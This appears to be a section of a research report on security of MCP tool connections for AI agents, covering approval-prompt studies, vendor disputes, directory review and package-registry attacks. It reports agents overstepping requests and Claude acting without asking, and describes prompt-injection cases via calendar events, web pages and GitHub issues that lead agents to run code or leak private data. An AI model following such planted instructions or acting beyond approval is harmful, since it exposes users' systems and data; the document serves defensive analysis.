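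Many users also choose to see fewer approval prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic report reposted by The Greek Courier, found that users let Claude Code run without any manual approval more often as they gained experience. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They may be replacing step-by-step approval with general supervision, which could work for code they can correct later but not for a permanent deletion. The report also notes that Claude Code asked about every action by default at the time, so some users may have just been changing a setting they had never liked.

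Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time, and 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. These answers are self-reported and may overstate how careful people are.

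### Tests with planted requests

To find out what people miss, researchers have to include requests that participants should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and told them they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

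This is strong evidence that approval prompts can fail even when the danger is visible in the text. The decline also fits approval fatigue, but most testers missed the command even early on, so fatigue cannot be the whole explanation. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than the manager would be with a live database. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing manual approval with its own automated check.

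People did better in an experiment closer to the manager's situation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One of those seven was permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Of the 34 participants who were asked to approve each action, 12 (35%) allowed the deletion.

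About two-thirds therefore refused an unrequested deletion, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants also saw many unwanted actions in a short session, which may have made them more alert than people are in ordinary use. The timesheet deletion was also unrelated to the assigned task. A manager who has just asked for a deletion would find it harder to spot that the wrong customer was about to be deleted.

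People are also poor at noticing when an agent is working against them. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with a deliberately compromised agent. Only 8.6% noticed the attack. The experiment tested trust in the agent's work more broadly, so the figure is not a refusal rate for approval prompts. But it suggests that the manager should not rely on the model's explanation of why record 4821 must be removed.

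### Habits carried from one host to another

When a host doesn't ask for approval, the manager has to guess why. For *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission setting. In agent mode, where ChatGPT controls a remote browser, they found no way to approve or deny actions, and ChatGPT accessed Gmail without asking.

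Claude's chat application had a "Needs approval" setting, but Claude sometimes acted without asking. In one test it created an email draft, and the browser's technical log marked the call as not requiring approval. Claude said it had inferred permission from the researchers' request. Michael and Roesner concluded that a model was reviewing some calls without the user being told, and found no way to turn this off other than revoking access to the tool.

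The lack of a prompt can therefore mean that a call is harmless, that the user allowed it earlier, that a model approved it, or that the host never asks. A manager used to ChatGPT asking before every deletion might assume that no prompt means no deletion, which is not true in Copilot cloud agent. Someone who has clicked through hundreds of needless prompts in one host may also do so in another that asks only about serious actions.

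Both effects are plausible conjectures. No published experiment appears to have accustomed people to one host's prompts and then measured how they behave in another, and Salerno and colleagues could not compare their survey answers by tool. The closest evidence comes from Yan's experiment, in which participants reported feeling highly in control under all three permission systems, although one blocked noticeably fewer unwanted actions. People may therefore be bad at judging how well a host protects them, but each participant used only one system, so the experiment did not test whether habits carry over from one system to another.

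In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could have people practise with a host that asks before deletions, move half of them to one that doesn't, and see how many check the database afterwards.

### Fewer prompts and better prompts

Defenders of approval prompts can reply that these failures happen because hosts ask too often and don't explain enough. The evidence that better explanations help is stronger than the evidence that fewer prompts do.

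*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what an approval prompt should contain. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are allowed, and the file name looks normal. The user can recognise the problem only if they know how the agent made the file.

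The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the prompt. Each person judged six harmless and six unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The inputs, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
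| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Showing more of the relevant facts accounted for most of the improvement. Adding the consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, by an estimated 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but this effect is uncertain, with a range from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 more. With the best version, people took twice as long to judge requests as with the short description and still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe ones. Half of all requests in the study were unsafe, so it cannot show whether people would keep reading such detailed prompts when almost every request is harmless.

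Yan's experiment gives little support to the idea that showing fewer prompts is enough to help users catch unwanted actions. In one group, a model automatically allowed eight of the 11 requested actions and asked participants about the other three and all seven unwanted ones. These participants approved 46% of the unwanted actions, compared with 40% among people who saw all 18 prompts. However, 18 prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue, in which case removing some would make little difference.

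A third group wrote their own rules in advance for reading private data, spending, sending and deleting. For each rule they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140. They saw about 11 prompts each but blocked only 40% of unwanted actions, compared with 60% in the group that approved everything by hand. Yan added some participants to this group after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomised. Participants had explicitly approved most of the unwanted actions that went through.

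Timing can also matter. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compares confirmations during a task with the common practice of letting users inspect only the final result. Salerno and colleagues report that its 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps. This is stronger evidence about users' preferences than about their ability to catch problems.

Anthropic's "auto mode" lets a model decide which calls to block. It stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, it missed 17%. In most of those misses, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

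To resist prompt injection, the check in the design that Anthropic described does not read the results that tools return. It would see the request to remove a duplicate and the call to delete record 4821, but not the list showing whose record that is. The manager knows which customer's record to delete, and could still make the better decision if the prompt gave the customer's name.

The tool provider can help with this on any host that displays inputs. `delete_record` could require the customer's name and email address along with the record number, and the server could refuse the call if they don't match. The prompt would then identify the customer in terms the manager understands. If the duplicates share a name and email address, the tool could also require the date of the last order. Salerno and colleagues also recommend that prompts show whether an action can be undone. The host would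 have to get that information from the provider.

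## Disputes over which party must fix a flaw

A tool provider and a host's maker can each make an approval prompt safer. But when researchers report a flaw that several parties could fix, each party may say that another should fix it. In the largest such dispute over MCP, Anthropic and the security company OX Security agreed about what the software did but disagreed about who should stop attackers from exploiting it.

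### What OX Security reported

A host starts a local server by passing a command, usually from a settings file, to a development kit that runs it. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reported that MCP's official kits run whatever command they receive. A kit can check whether the program is an MCP server only after starting it. If the command does something else, such as deleting files, the kit returns an error, but the command has already run.

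This is harmless when the office manager chooses the program and writes the settings, but dangerous when an outsider can supply the command. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes four ways this happened. Some web applications let people add a server through a settings page, in some cases without logging in. Others allowed only certain commands, but attackers could get around their filters. A third group did not offer local servers on the settings page but still accepted one if an attacker altered the request. In coding hosts, prompt injection could lead the model to change the settings file.

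Abderrahmane Smimite, whose team makes an MCP server, considers the finding narrower than its headline suggests because the danger lies in untrusted settings reaching the host. On this view, the provider of a remote server, such as the office manager's records server, has nothing to fix, though its customers could still be harmed. If a malicious instruction made one of the manager's hosts add a local server, that server would run with the manager's permissions. It could use any customer database key stored on the computer, and no host would show a prompt for `delete_record` because the server would not need to call it.

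OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* estimates that the flaw affects software with more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations in total. OX is a security vendor and announced new product features alongside these figures. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* calls the download figure plausible but unverified. The figure appears to be the sum of three numbers given in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*: 73 million downloads of MCP's Python kit, 57 million of LiteLLM and 22 million of FastMCP. LiteLLM and FastMCP both depend on the kit, so the sum may count one installation twice. A download also doesn't show that an outsider can reach the settings.

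OX's tests are better evidence than its totals because its researchers ran commands on six live platforms with real users. According to Patch Day Alert, there were no known, confirmed criminal attacks when it covered the report.

### Anthropic's answer and the fixes that followed

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. In the reply that flyingpenguin quotes, Anthropic called the behaviour an explicit part of how local servers work and added, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default." OX says Anthropic also made developers responsible for cleaning the input. That may be a fair summary of a longer exchange, but the quoted reply does not include it. LangChain, which makes software for building AI applications, directly told OX that an application's author must check input from untrusted sources.

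Patch Day Alert reports that Anthropic revised its security notice about a week after OX privately disclosed the flaw. The revised notice said that adapters for local servers "should be used with caution", but Anthropic did not change the design. OX told Anthropic that it intended to publish its report, Anthropic did not object, and the report came out on 15 April. On 20 July, *The MCP stdio RCE Vulnerability* (Tiwari, 2026) still described the kits as launching commands without validation.

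The position seems not to have changed since. An undated copy of Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains that a malicious local server can already run any code, because someone has started it. The kit's local connection "is not a sandbox", and anyone who wants to run a server with fewer permissions than the host must enforce that separation. However, the Model Context Protocol project lists the isolation of local servers as a matter for its transports working group, so a change remains possible. The same page treats hardening guides for particular hosts as product documentation, not protocol work.

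Who could order a change is also less clear than OX's report suggests. Anthropic had already given MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation when OX made contact. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* notes that Anthropic remains responsible for the kits where the behaviour originates.

Because the kits themselves did not change, each project that used them had to decide what to do. The table follows OX Security's advisory, except that the LangFlow dates come from the company's technical account and the Flowise fix comes from Patch Day Alert. Some projects may have released fixes since.

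| Project | Response | What its users were left with |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Released a fixed version | An update to install |
| Flowise | Released a fixed version | An update to install |
| DocsGPT and Letta | Fixed their own hosted services | Exposure for people running their own copies |
| Upsonic | Added a warning | The same feature, with the risk explained |
| LangFlow | Acknowledged the report on 18 March, after OX sent it on 11 January | Exposure in all versions |
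| GPT Researcher and Agent Zero | No fix recorded | Exposure in the latest versions |

### One fix at the source or many downstream

OX argues that a single change to the official kits would protect every project built on them, whereas thousands of teams must now solve the same problem separately. Many of those teams had already made the same mistake, and the kits contained no warning about it. OX's best example is Flowise, a tool for building AI workflows. Its developers knew about the risk, permitted only certain programs and removed special characters from the input. OX got past these controls in one step because a permitted program could start others. Teams that have never heard of the risk are unlikely to do better.

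According to flyingpenguin, OX proposed four changes, and Anthropic declined them all. The kits could start servers only from a manifest, a fixed declaration that replaces the free-form command. They could also block high-risk programs by default, or make developers switch on a "dangerous mode" before using commands that vary. Finally, marketplaces could require security declarations signed by verified developers. flyingpenguin's author, who sells a competing gateway based on the same argument, considers the refusal an evasion of responsibility.

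*If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (Hirschberg, 2026) is the best reply. Ben Hirschberg, the technology chief of another security company, ARMO, accepts that the downstream projects had real bugs but rejects the claim that MCP's design caused them. For years, programmers' tools have started programs named in settings files. A package from npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, can run a script during installation. Jupyter, a program for interactive notebooks, has read commands from a very similar file since about 2015.

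Hirschberg's most useful comparison is with Git, which programmers use to track changes to code. Git deliberately runs any script in a certain folder. In 2024, researchers found that a malicious project could place a script in that folder while being copied. Git's developers treated this as a serious vulnerability. The flaw was that a stranger's file could get into the folder, and running scripts from it was still a normal feature. By this reasoning, an application that lets strangers fill in a command has the flaw, and only that application has the information needed to tell which of its users to trust.

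A software developer commenting on the Tom's Hardware article objects that, even if the kit allowed only a few startup commands, an attacker who also supplied the server could move the harmful code into it. The code would then run when the server started.

The Flowise case also weakens OX's proposal to put a list of permitted programs in the official kits. That list could fail as Flowise's did, because some programs people use to start servers exist to run other software. A manifest would be much stronger because it would specify the whole command, not just the program's name. However, people could then start only servers declared in advance, and somebody would have to check the declarations.

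The "dangerous mode" switch is the easiest proposal to implement, and it would probably have helped in some of OX's cases but not in others. Letta and DocsGPT did not offer local servers on their settings pages, so their developers would have had no reason to turn the switch on, and the kit would have refused the altered request. LangFlow intentionally lets users add local servers, so its developers would have turned the switch on. Strangers could still have got in, because LangFlow gave a session token to anyone who asked. LangFlow needs a proper login, which no development kit can supply. Flowise's developers already knew about the danger, so they would have learned nothing new from a warning.

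Both sides are therefore partly right. A kit cannot distinguish a harmful command from a useful one, and Anthropic's design is reasonable for a person who configures their own computer. But the word "default" in Anthropic's reply is hard to defend. Defaults matter most to developers who have not thought about a risk, and these developers received a function that accepts any command without a warning. A switch would have made them decide whether to accept that risk. It would also have broken existing applications until their developers turned it on, and some would have turned it on without thinking.

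Cantina, a security company, points out that MCP's guidance already covers the danger of setting up local servers, so host makers had been warned. The kits do not check whether anyone followed the guidance.

### How much the user had to do

The fourth route goes through coding hosts and, unlike the others, attacks the host's user rather than a public web server. OX lists Windsurf, Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot as affected, but an attack required less user action in Windsurf than in the rest.

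In the Windsurf demonstration, the user visited a malicious website and copied a prompt that looked legitimate. The site served Windsurf different content that included an instruction to add a local server. Windsurf changed its settings file without showing the user the change, and the command ran with no further action. OX calls this a "zero-click" attack, although the user had to copy the prompt and give it to Windsurf.

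The other hosts asked for at least one approval before the model could edit the file. Cursor rejected the report on the grounds that the user has to accept the edit. Google replied that the behaviour in Gemini CLI was a known issue, with no fix planned in the near term. According to OX, however, a user could approve the edit without knowing what it contained. MCP's rule on displaying commands, SEP-1024, covers one-click installation and doesn't clearly extend to a settings file that a model rewrites.

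The approval also affected how the flaw was recorded. Researchers and software makers number known vulnerabilities in CVE, a public catalogue that security teams use to find out what to update. OX's research led to a CVE number for only one of the coding hosts, Windsurf, because the makers of the others did not count an action the user had approved as a vulnerability. A firm that relied on the catalogue would learn about Windsurf's problem but might never learn that a careless click could have the same result in another host.

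Hirschberg rates MCP's protection in Claude Desktop and Cursor as medium because both require approval for each server and a restart. He considers some other programming tools worse. In VS Code and Cursor, for example, opening a project can run a setup command on the user's computer without any approval. He notes that the older tools assume a person has looked at the file containing such a command before the program reads it, but a coding agent can now write that file in response to text on a web page.

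He recommends the method used by direnv, a tool that loads settings when a programmer enters a folder. Direnv ties the user's approval to the exact contents of the file, so the user must approve the file again after any edit. A host could do the same for its list of servers. The user would still have to understand the new command, but the model could not replace an approved command without the user's knowledge.

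### Claude Desktop extensions

On 9 February 2026, the security company LayerX published a case in which the user had installed every program involved, unlike the OX dispute, where an outsider supplied the program.

Claude Desktop extensions are packages that add local servers to Anthropic's desktop host. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes an attack that begins with a calendar event containing malicious instructions. When the user asks Claude to deal with the calendar, even in words as vague as "take care of it", Claude reads the event through a calendar connector and follows the instructions by calling a second extension that can run code on the computer. These extensions run outside any sandbox, so the code has the user's full permissions. LayerX reports a severity score of 10 out of 10 and estimates that the flaw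 affects 50 extensions and more than 10,000 active users.

Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* repeats the claim that the victim need not click anything. The attack itself requires no click, but the user must first have installed a tool that runs code and then asked Claude to act on the calendar.

LayerX says Anthropic decided not to fix the problem at that time. PointGuard AI, another security company, says the reason was that users determine permissions through their own configuration, but this second-hand paraphrase is weak evidence of Anthropic's policy. CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not dispute the facts. It also describes a wider argument about whether AI companies must ship secure products or customers' security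 chiefs must adjust the settings.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision to users. Someone who installs a tool for running code has accepted that it will run code, and Anthropic cannot remove that ability without making the tool useless. The calendar connector also worked correctly. A user who doesn't want the risk can remove either one.

The user approved two tools separately, but the model combined them. Few people would expect a calendar invitation from a stranger to reach a program that runs code. As with `list_records` and `send_email`, only the host had access to both tools and could detect that outside text was about to trigger a dangerous call. It could then have asked for the user's approval while leaving both extensions installed. Without such a check, users have to identify and avoid dangerous combinations themselves.

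### Private data and the GitHub server

A tool can also leak data when it is the only one involved. In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with GitHub's own MCP server. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, in a public code repository, and the researchers posted one that contained instructions for an AI model. When the repository's owner asked an agent to review the open issues, the model followed the instructions. It read the owner's private repositories and put details from them into a public pull request.

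Invariant Labs argued that the problem was not a bug in the server's code and that GitHub could not solve it through the server alone. The owner's account was allowed to read the private repositories and write to the public one, so each call passed GitHub's permission checks. The researchers recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session and monitoring how data moved between its calls.

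This puts most of the work on hosts and users, but GitHub, as the owner of the service, decides how narrowly people can limit a token and what the default limits are. The restricted GitHub server built into Copilot cloud agent would block the leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated, but people who connect the GitHub server to another host have to choose a narrow token themselves.

The office manager's equivalent would be a server that could both read customers' records and publish text on the firm's website. A note from one customer could then lead the model to publish another customer's details, without deleting anything or using a second server.

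### Three kinds of responsibility gap

These disputes involve three different kinds of responsibility gap, and a single case can contain more than one.

| Kind of gap | Example | Who could close it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the duty | No binding MCP rule makes any party stop private data from leaving through a later, permitted call | The host, which handles both calls; the account's owner, by narrowing the token |
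| A party has the duty but cannot perform it | A user must approve a change to a settings file without seeing what it contains | The host, by showing the change |
| Only some hosts perform the duty | Cursor asked before the model edited its list of servers, but Windsurf did not | The makers of the remaining hosts |

The GitHub case is mostly a gap of the first kind. GitHub checked the account's rights, and the model's calls stayed within them, but the check did not cover moving data from a private place to a public one. A new rule could help, provided it made the host responsible, since a server that receives one call at a time cannot always determine where the data came from.

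Stricter wording would not fix the second kind of gap. MCP's documents already state that users should understand what they authorise, and saying so more firmly would not show them the contents of a hidden edit. Someone has to give the user the missing information or move the duty to a party that has it. The LayerX dispute is largely about whether such a gap exists. Anthropic's reported answer is adequate if users can be expected to foresee dangerous combinations of extensions. Otherwise, the duty has to move to the host. Researchers could test this by showing people a realistic list of installed extensions and asking which pairs an outsider could exploit.

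The third kind should be the easiest to close, because some hosts have already shown that the check is practical. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* cites GitHub's own installation, an exception in OX's tests, as proof that a check at installation is possible. But a check in one host does not protect users while they are using another host that lacks it.

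OX's main dispute with Anthropic doesn't fit neatly into one row. LiteLLM's developers were responsible for controlling their settings page and eventually did so, which suggests that the duty was assigned to the right party. Flowise's first attempt shows that even a willing developer can perform this duty badly. No rule required the makers of the kits to warn developers that a stranger's command would run before any check, so nobody was responsible for giving that warning.

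## How AI tools are listed, reviewed and updated, compared with software packages

The maker of a host can review a server for its directory before anyone connects to it. But the review covers only that maker's hosts and the version of the server that was reviewed. The office manager's records server could pass one company's review, never be reviewed by another, and later change. Package registries, from which programmers install other people's code, have had a similar problem for much longer.

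### Anthropic's directory

Anthropic runs one directory for all its Claude products. Providers of remote servers submit the server's address through a portal. The portal reads the list of tools from the live server and flags any without a title or annotation. Anthropic requires a read-only or destructive label on every tool because Claude can run read-only tools without asking but always asks before running destructive ones. As of April 2026, Anthropic attributed 30% of rejections to missing annotations.

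Anthropic also rejects any tool that can both read and write, so a provider cannot hide a delete operation in a general-purpose tool. It rejects descriptions that contain hidden instructions or tell Claude to call tools the user did not ask for. Anthropic does most of this checking with an automatic scan of each submission and by default lists the server with a "Community" label, so a person may never look at it. If the software flags a server as highly useful to Claude users, Anthropic may choose it for a closer review, in which staff run every tool. A server that passes gets a checkmark and the label "Verified". Providers cannot apply for this review, and Anthropic chooses servers by how useful they are, not by how much damage they could do.

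The checkmark means that Anthropic tested the tools for quality and compatibility, which is less than many users would assume. Anthropic says that verification "isn't a security audit". An apparently older copy of its *Connector verification* described Verified servers as reviewed "for quality and security", so the company seems to have narrowed its claim. The new wording is more accurate, because a reviewer could call `delete_record` on a test account and see a sample record disappear without learning whether the server also sent a copy to somebody else.

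Once a server is listed, its provider can add, change or remove tools by updating the server, without resubmitting it. Anthropic is stricter with plugins, which are packages of files, and scans each new version before publishing it. An apparently older copy of Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* also said there was "no scheduled re-review" of servers. The current page omits that sentence, and Anthropic's directory policy mentions "ongoing reviews" without giving a timetable.

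This matters most for the labels. Suppose the records server passes review with `delete_record` correctly marked as destructive, and the provider later marks it as read-only, by mistake or on purpose. The update process doesn't require anyone to approve the new label, so Claude might then delete records without asking. A reviewer must approve changes to the tool names shown on the listing page, but not changes to what the tools do.

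### OpenAI's directory

OpenAI asks for more than Anthropic does before it lists a server. ChatGPT and Codex share a directory of plugins, and a plugin can include a connection to a remote server. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the provider must verify its identity as a person or business and prove that it controls the server's domain by hosting a code there. Anthropic does not ask for this proof. After automated checks, OpenAI's review team receives a test account, a video, five requests that the plugin should handle, and three that it should refuse or handle in some other safe way.

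OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require true-or-false values for three of the four annotations. They also ban tools that can perform operations the provider has not listed separately for review. The directory shows the developer's verified name, which helps users identify who would be responsible if something went wrong but is not a safety rating. OpenAI displays some plugins more prominently because they are useful and users like them.

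The two companies' labelling rules differ slightly. In its checklist, Anthropic asks for a destructive label on tools that "modify or delete data", whereas OpenAI wants that label set to false for tools that only add something. If the records server had an `add_record` tool, a provider who read Anthropic's rule literally would mark it destructive, and OpenAI's reviewers might object. The server normally sends the same label to both hosts, so the provider would have to choose which company's rule to follow.

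OpenAI's main advantage is how it handles changes. It scans listed servers daily and compares their tools with the definitions it has published. Under OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, a new tool stays unavailable until it passes automated checks. If the provider changes a tool's description, inputs or annotations, users keep the old definition until the new one passes. A deleted tool disappears as soon as a scan detects the deletion. OpenAI would therefore hold back the false read-only label on `delete_record`, at least until its software had checked the label.

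Previously, even a small change to a description needed a new submission and review, as a developer learned in jbrodriguez's forum thread *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*. In another thread, *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a developer reported waiting about two weeks for approval. Automated checks are much quicker, so providers have less reason to delay correcting a bad description, but a person may not review the change.

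Neither system covers the server's code, and neither do the frozen copies in ChatGPT workspaces. OpenAI acknowledges that "server changes take effect before a scan can discover or approve them." If the code changed but the tool's definition did not, the daily scan would not detect the change.

### The open MCP Registry

The Model Context Protocol's public registry launched in September 2025 and was still in preview in May 2026. It is a shared source of server records for other catalogues to copy and improve (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Each record contains what the provider has reported about a server, such as its name and its package location or remote address.

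Publishers must prove, through a GitHub account or an internet domain, that they control the name they publish under. This stops a stranger from publishing under a company's name, but Model Context Protocol leaves code scanning to others. Its *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal material and servers that do not work, but they keep buggy servers and those with known vulnerabilities. Even the rule about broken servers seems hard to apply. Fewer than half of the local servers in Afsar's random sample from this registry started, although some of the others may have needed a key or a setting.

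A published record cannot be edited, so the provider has to submit a new version to correct it. For a remote server, this keeps the address in that record the same, but the program running at that address can still change.

The registry's maintainers expect the catalogues that copy it to vet the servers, but many apparently do not. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that OX Security found no marketplace vetting across 15,465 indexed servers. Some were at expired domains, which a stranger could register and use to answer calls meant for the old server.

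Automatic security scores are not yet a good substitute. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, discusses a July study, *Rethinking MCP Security*, which found that existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky and that these ratings were unreliable. Schipper's own scanner put 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. If a catalogue displayed a score from either source next to the records server, the manager would learn more about the scanner than about the server.

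| | Anthropic's directory | OpenAI's directory | MCP Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks a new server | Software; staff also test it for the Verified label | Software, then a review team | Software checks who controls the name |
| What users see | "Verified" or "Community" | The developer's verified name | A name the publisher controls; any rating comes from another catalogue |
| Provider changes a tool's description or label | No resubmission | Old definition stays until the new one passes automated checks | No check of the live server |
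| Provider changes only the remote server's code | Takes effect at once | Takes effect at once | Takes effect at once |

### The same server in three hosts

A provider does not need a listing to reach users. Suppose the records server has a Community listing in Anthropic's directory, and the manager connects it to Claude Desktop from there. The provider has never submitted the server to OpenAI, so the manager copies its address into ChatGPT. The manager's code editor has a catalogue that copies the open registry, but the provider has not published the server there either, so the manager adds the address to a settings file. All three hosts now call the same server, but only Anthropic has screened it.

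The listed version of a server may also differ from the one a business uses. Anthropic lets a provider list a server with safe defaults and give business customers a second address with "elevated permissions". The listed version of the records server might offer only `list_records`, while the second address also offers `delete_record`. A manager who had seen the listing in Claude could easily believe that Anthropic had screened the tool that deletes customer records.

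Strict directory rules can also lead people to add tools that haven't been reviewed. Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse to list tools that transfer money. This protects people who use only the directories, but anyone else who wants such a tool has to add it by hand without a review, though this is arguably the kind of tool that most needs one.

ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) describes two servers on GitHub, reported by the security company Apiiro in November 2026, that promised to check users' reward points on cryptocurrency exchanges. People followed the instructions to copy the code and add it to Claude, Cursor or Cline. As soon as the host started the server, the server installed one program that stole data and another that hijacked the clipboard. Approval prompts for tools could not prevent this, because it happened before any tool call.

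### How far a removal reaches

If one of these catalogues removes a bad server, people who use that server through another host will probably not be told. Anthropic's directory is independent of the open registry, and neither company describes a way to pass a removal on to the other.

OpenAI can make a plugin unavailable in both ChatGPT and Codex. Anthropic's guide for providers explains how to delist a server but not what happens to people who have already connected it. According to Anthropic, when a listing's address changes, existing connections keep working at the old address and Claude shows them as "Custom". This suggests that connections to a delisted server might keep working too. Anthropic may handle a dangerous server differently, but a user could still add it again by address. Anthropic also cannot see connections that people make from other companies' hosts, so it has no list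 of those users to warn.

When the maintainers of the open registry remove a server, they mark its record as deleted. The Model Context Protocol project expects operators of other catalogues to copy the registry's data about once an hour and keep their own versions. Operators who check for deletions could therefore drop the server within an hour or so, but others might list it indefinitely. A host that already has the server's address does not need a catalogue to connect to it.

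The maintainers rely on package registries to remove malicious code. In *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, one of them reasons that the open registry does not host code, so services such as npm and PyPI, its counterpart for Python, are responsible for deleting it. Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* accordingly tell people to report a malicious server to the package registry first. This is sensible for a local server that people install from npm, because removing the package there affects new installations in every host. A remote server may have no package to remove. Its provider or web hosting company could shut it down, but no catalogue can do so for everyone.

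Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that coding agents install deprecated servers they learned about in training, including some with serious flaws that nobody is fixing. A warning in a directory does not prevent this if the agent never checks the directory.

### Package registries and the event-stream case

npm and PyPI began much as the open MCP Registry has. Anyone with an account could publish a package, and other people could install it within minutes without anybody having reviewed it. This made sharing code very easy, and programmers came to rely on packages by people they had never met.

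In 2018, the developer Dominic Tarr handed control of event-stream, an npm package with about two million downloads a week, to a volunteer who had offered to maintain it. In September the volunteer released a version that depended on a second package, flatmap-stream, which was harmless at the time. On 5 October a new version of flatmap-stream appeared with hidden code that stole from users of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. event-stream accepted newer versions of flatmap-stream automatically, so the code reached people who had not changed their version of event-stream.

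Another programmer reported the problem on 20 November, 46 days later, and npm removed the malicious package the following week. The attacker had used publishing rights that Tarr had given away, and had not broken into anything.

### Shai-Hulud and the registries' reforms

The Shai-Hulud attacks on npm, which began in September 2025, used stolen publishing access and spread automatically. When a developer installed an infected package, a script searched the computer for passwords and keys. If it found a token for publishing on npm, it released infected versions of that developer's packages, and it spread further when other people installed those. GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 compromised packages. A second wave in November hit hundreds more, and the security company Wiz found stolen data in more than 25,000 GitHub repositories.

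By then, both registries had made it harder to take over an account. npm required the maintainers of its most widely used packages to add a second login step during 2022, and PyPI required one for all users starting in January 2024. A second step stops a thief who has only a password. But developers also kept long-lived tokens so that automated systems could publish for them, and anyone who copied one could often publish without logging in.

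The registries therefore introduced "trusted publishing", PyPI in 2023 and npm in 2025. The maintainer names an automated build process that may release the package, and the registry gives that process a short-lived credential, so there is no permanent token to steal. The registry can also publish a signed record of the source code and build that produced a release. After the first Shai-Hulud wave, GitHub announced tighter limits on tokens, and npm revoked its old long-lived tokens in December 2025.

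In 2024, PyPI also added quarantine, which lets administrators hide a suspicious project from installers while they investigate, without deleting it. PyPI reported at the end of that year that it had quarantined about 140 projects, later releasing one and removing the others. This suggests that quarantine affected few legitimate projects, but it doesn't show how many people quarantine protected.

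There is less evidence that the publishing reforms reduce attacks. The second Shai-Hulud wave came after GitHub had announced its new limits but before it had revoked the old tokens, so it is not a fair test of those limits. The December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package on PyPI, is more informative. An attacker inserted malicious code into the project's automated build, and the trusted publishing process released it with valid records, which later helped investigators trace what had happened. A few days later the attacker published two more malicious versions using an old token that the project had not deleted. Trusted publishing removes this weakness when maintainers also revoke their old tokens.

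A verified build therefore shows where a package came from, but not whether it is safe. OpenAI's identity check and the open registry's name check also make it harder to impersonate someone, but a provider can pass them honestly and still publish something harmful.

MCP catalogues could easily adopt some of the package registries' other safeguards. In 2022 an attacker bought the expired domain behind a PyPI maintainer's email address and used it to take over the maintainer's account. PyPI now watches for expiring domains, and by August 2025 it had stopped trusting more than 1,800 email addresses. OX's findings suggest that MCP catalogues should run the same kind of check on the addresses of remote servers.

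### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, an AI tool distributed as a software package became malicious through an update. Postmark, a company that delivers email for businesses, had published code for an MCP server on GitHub. Somebody else copied the code and released it on npm as `postmark-mcp`. The first fifteen versions were harmless, but version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the npm publisher controlled.

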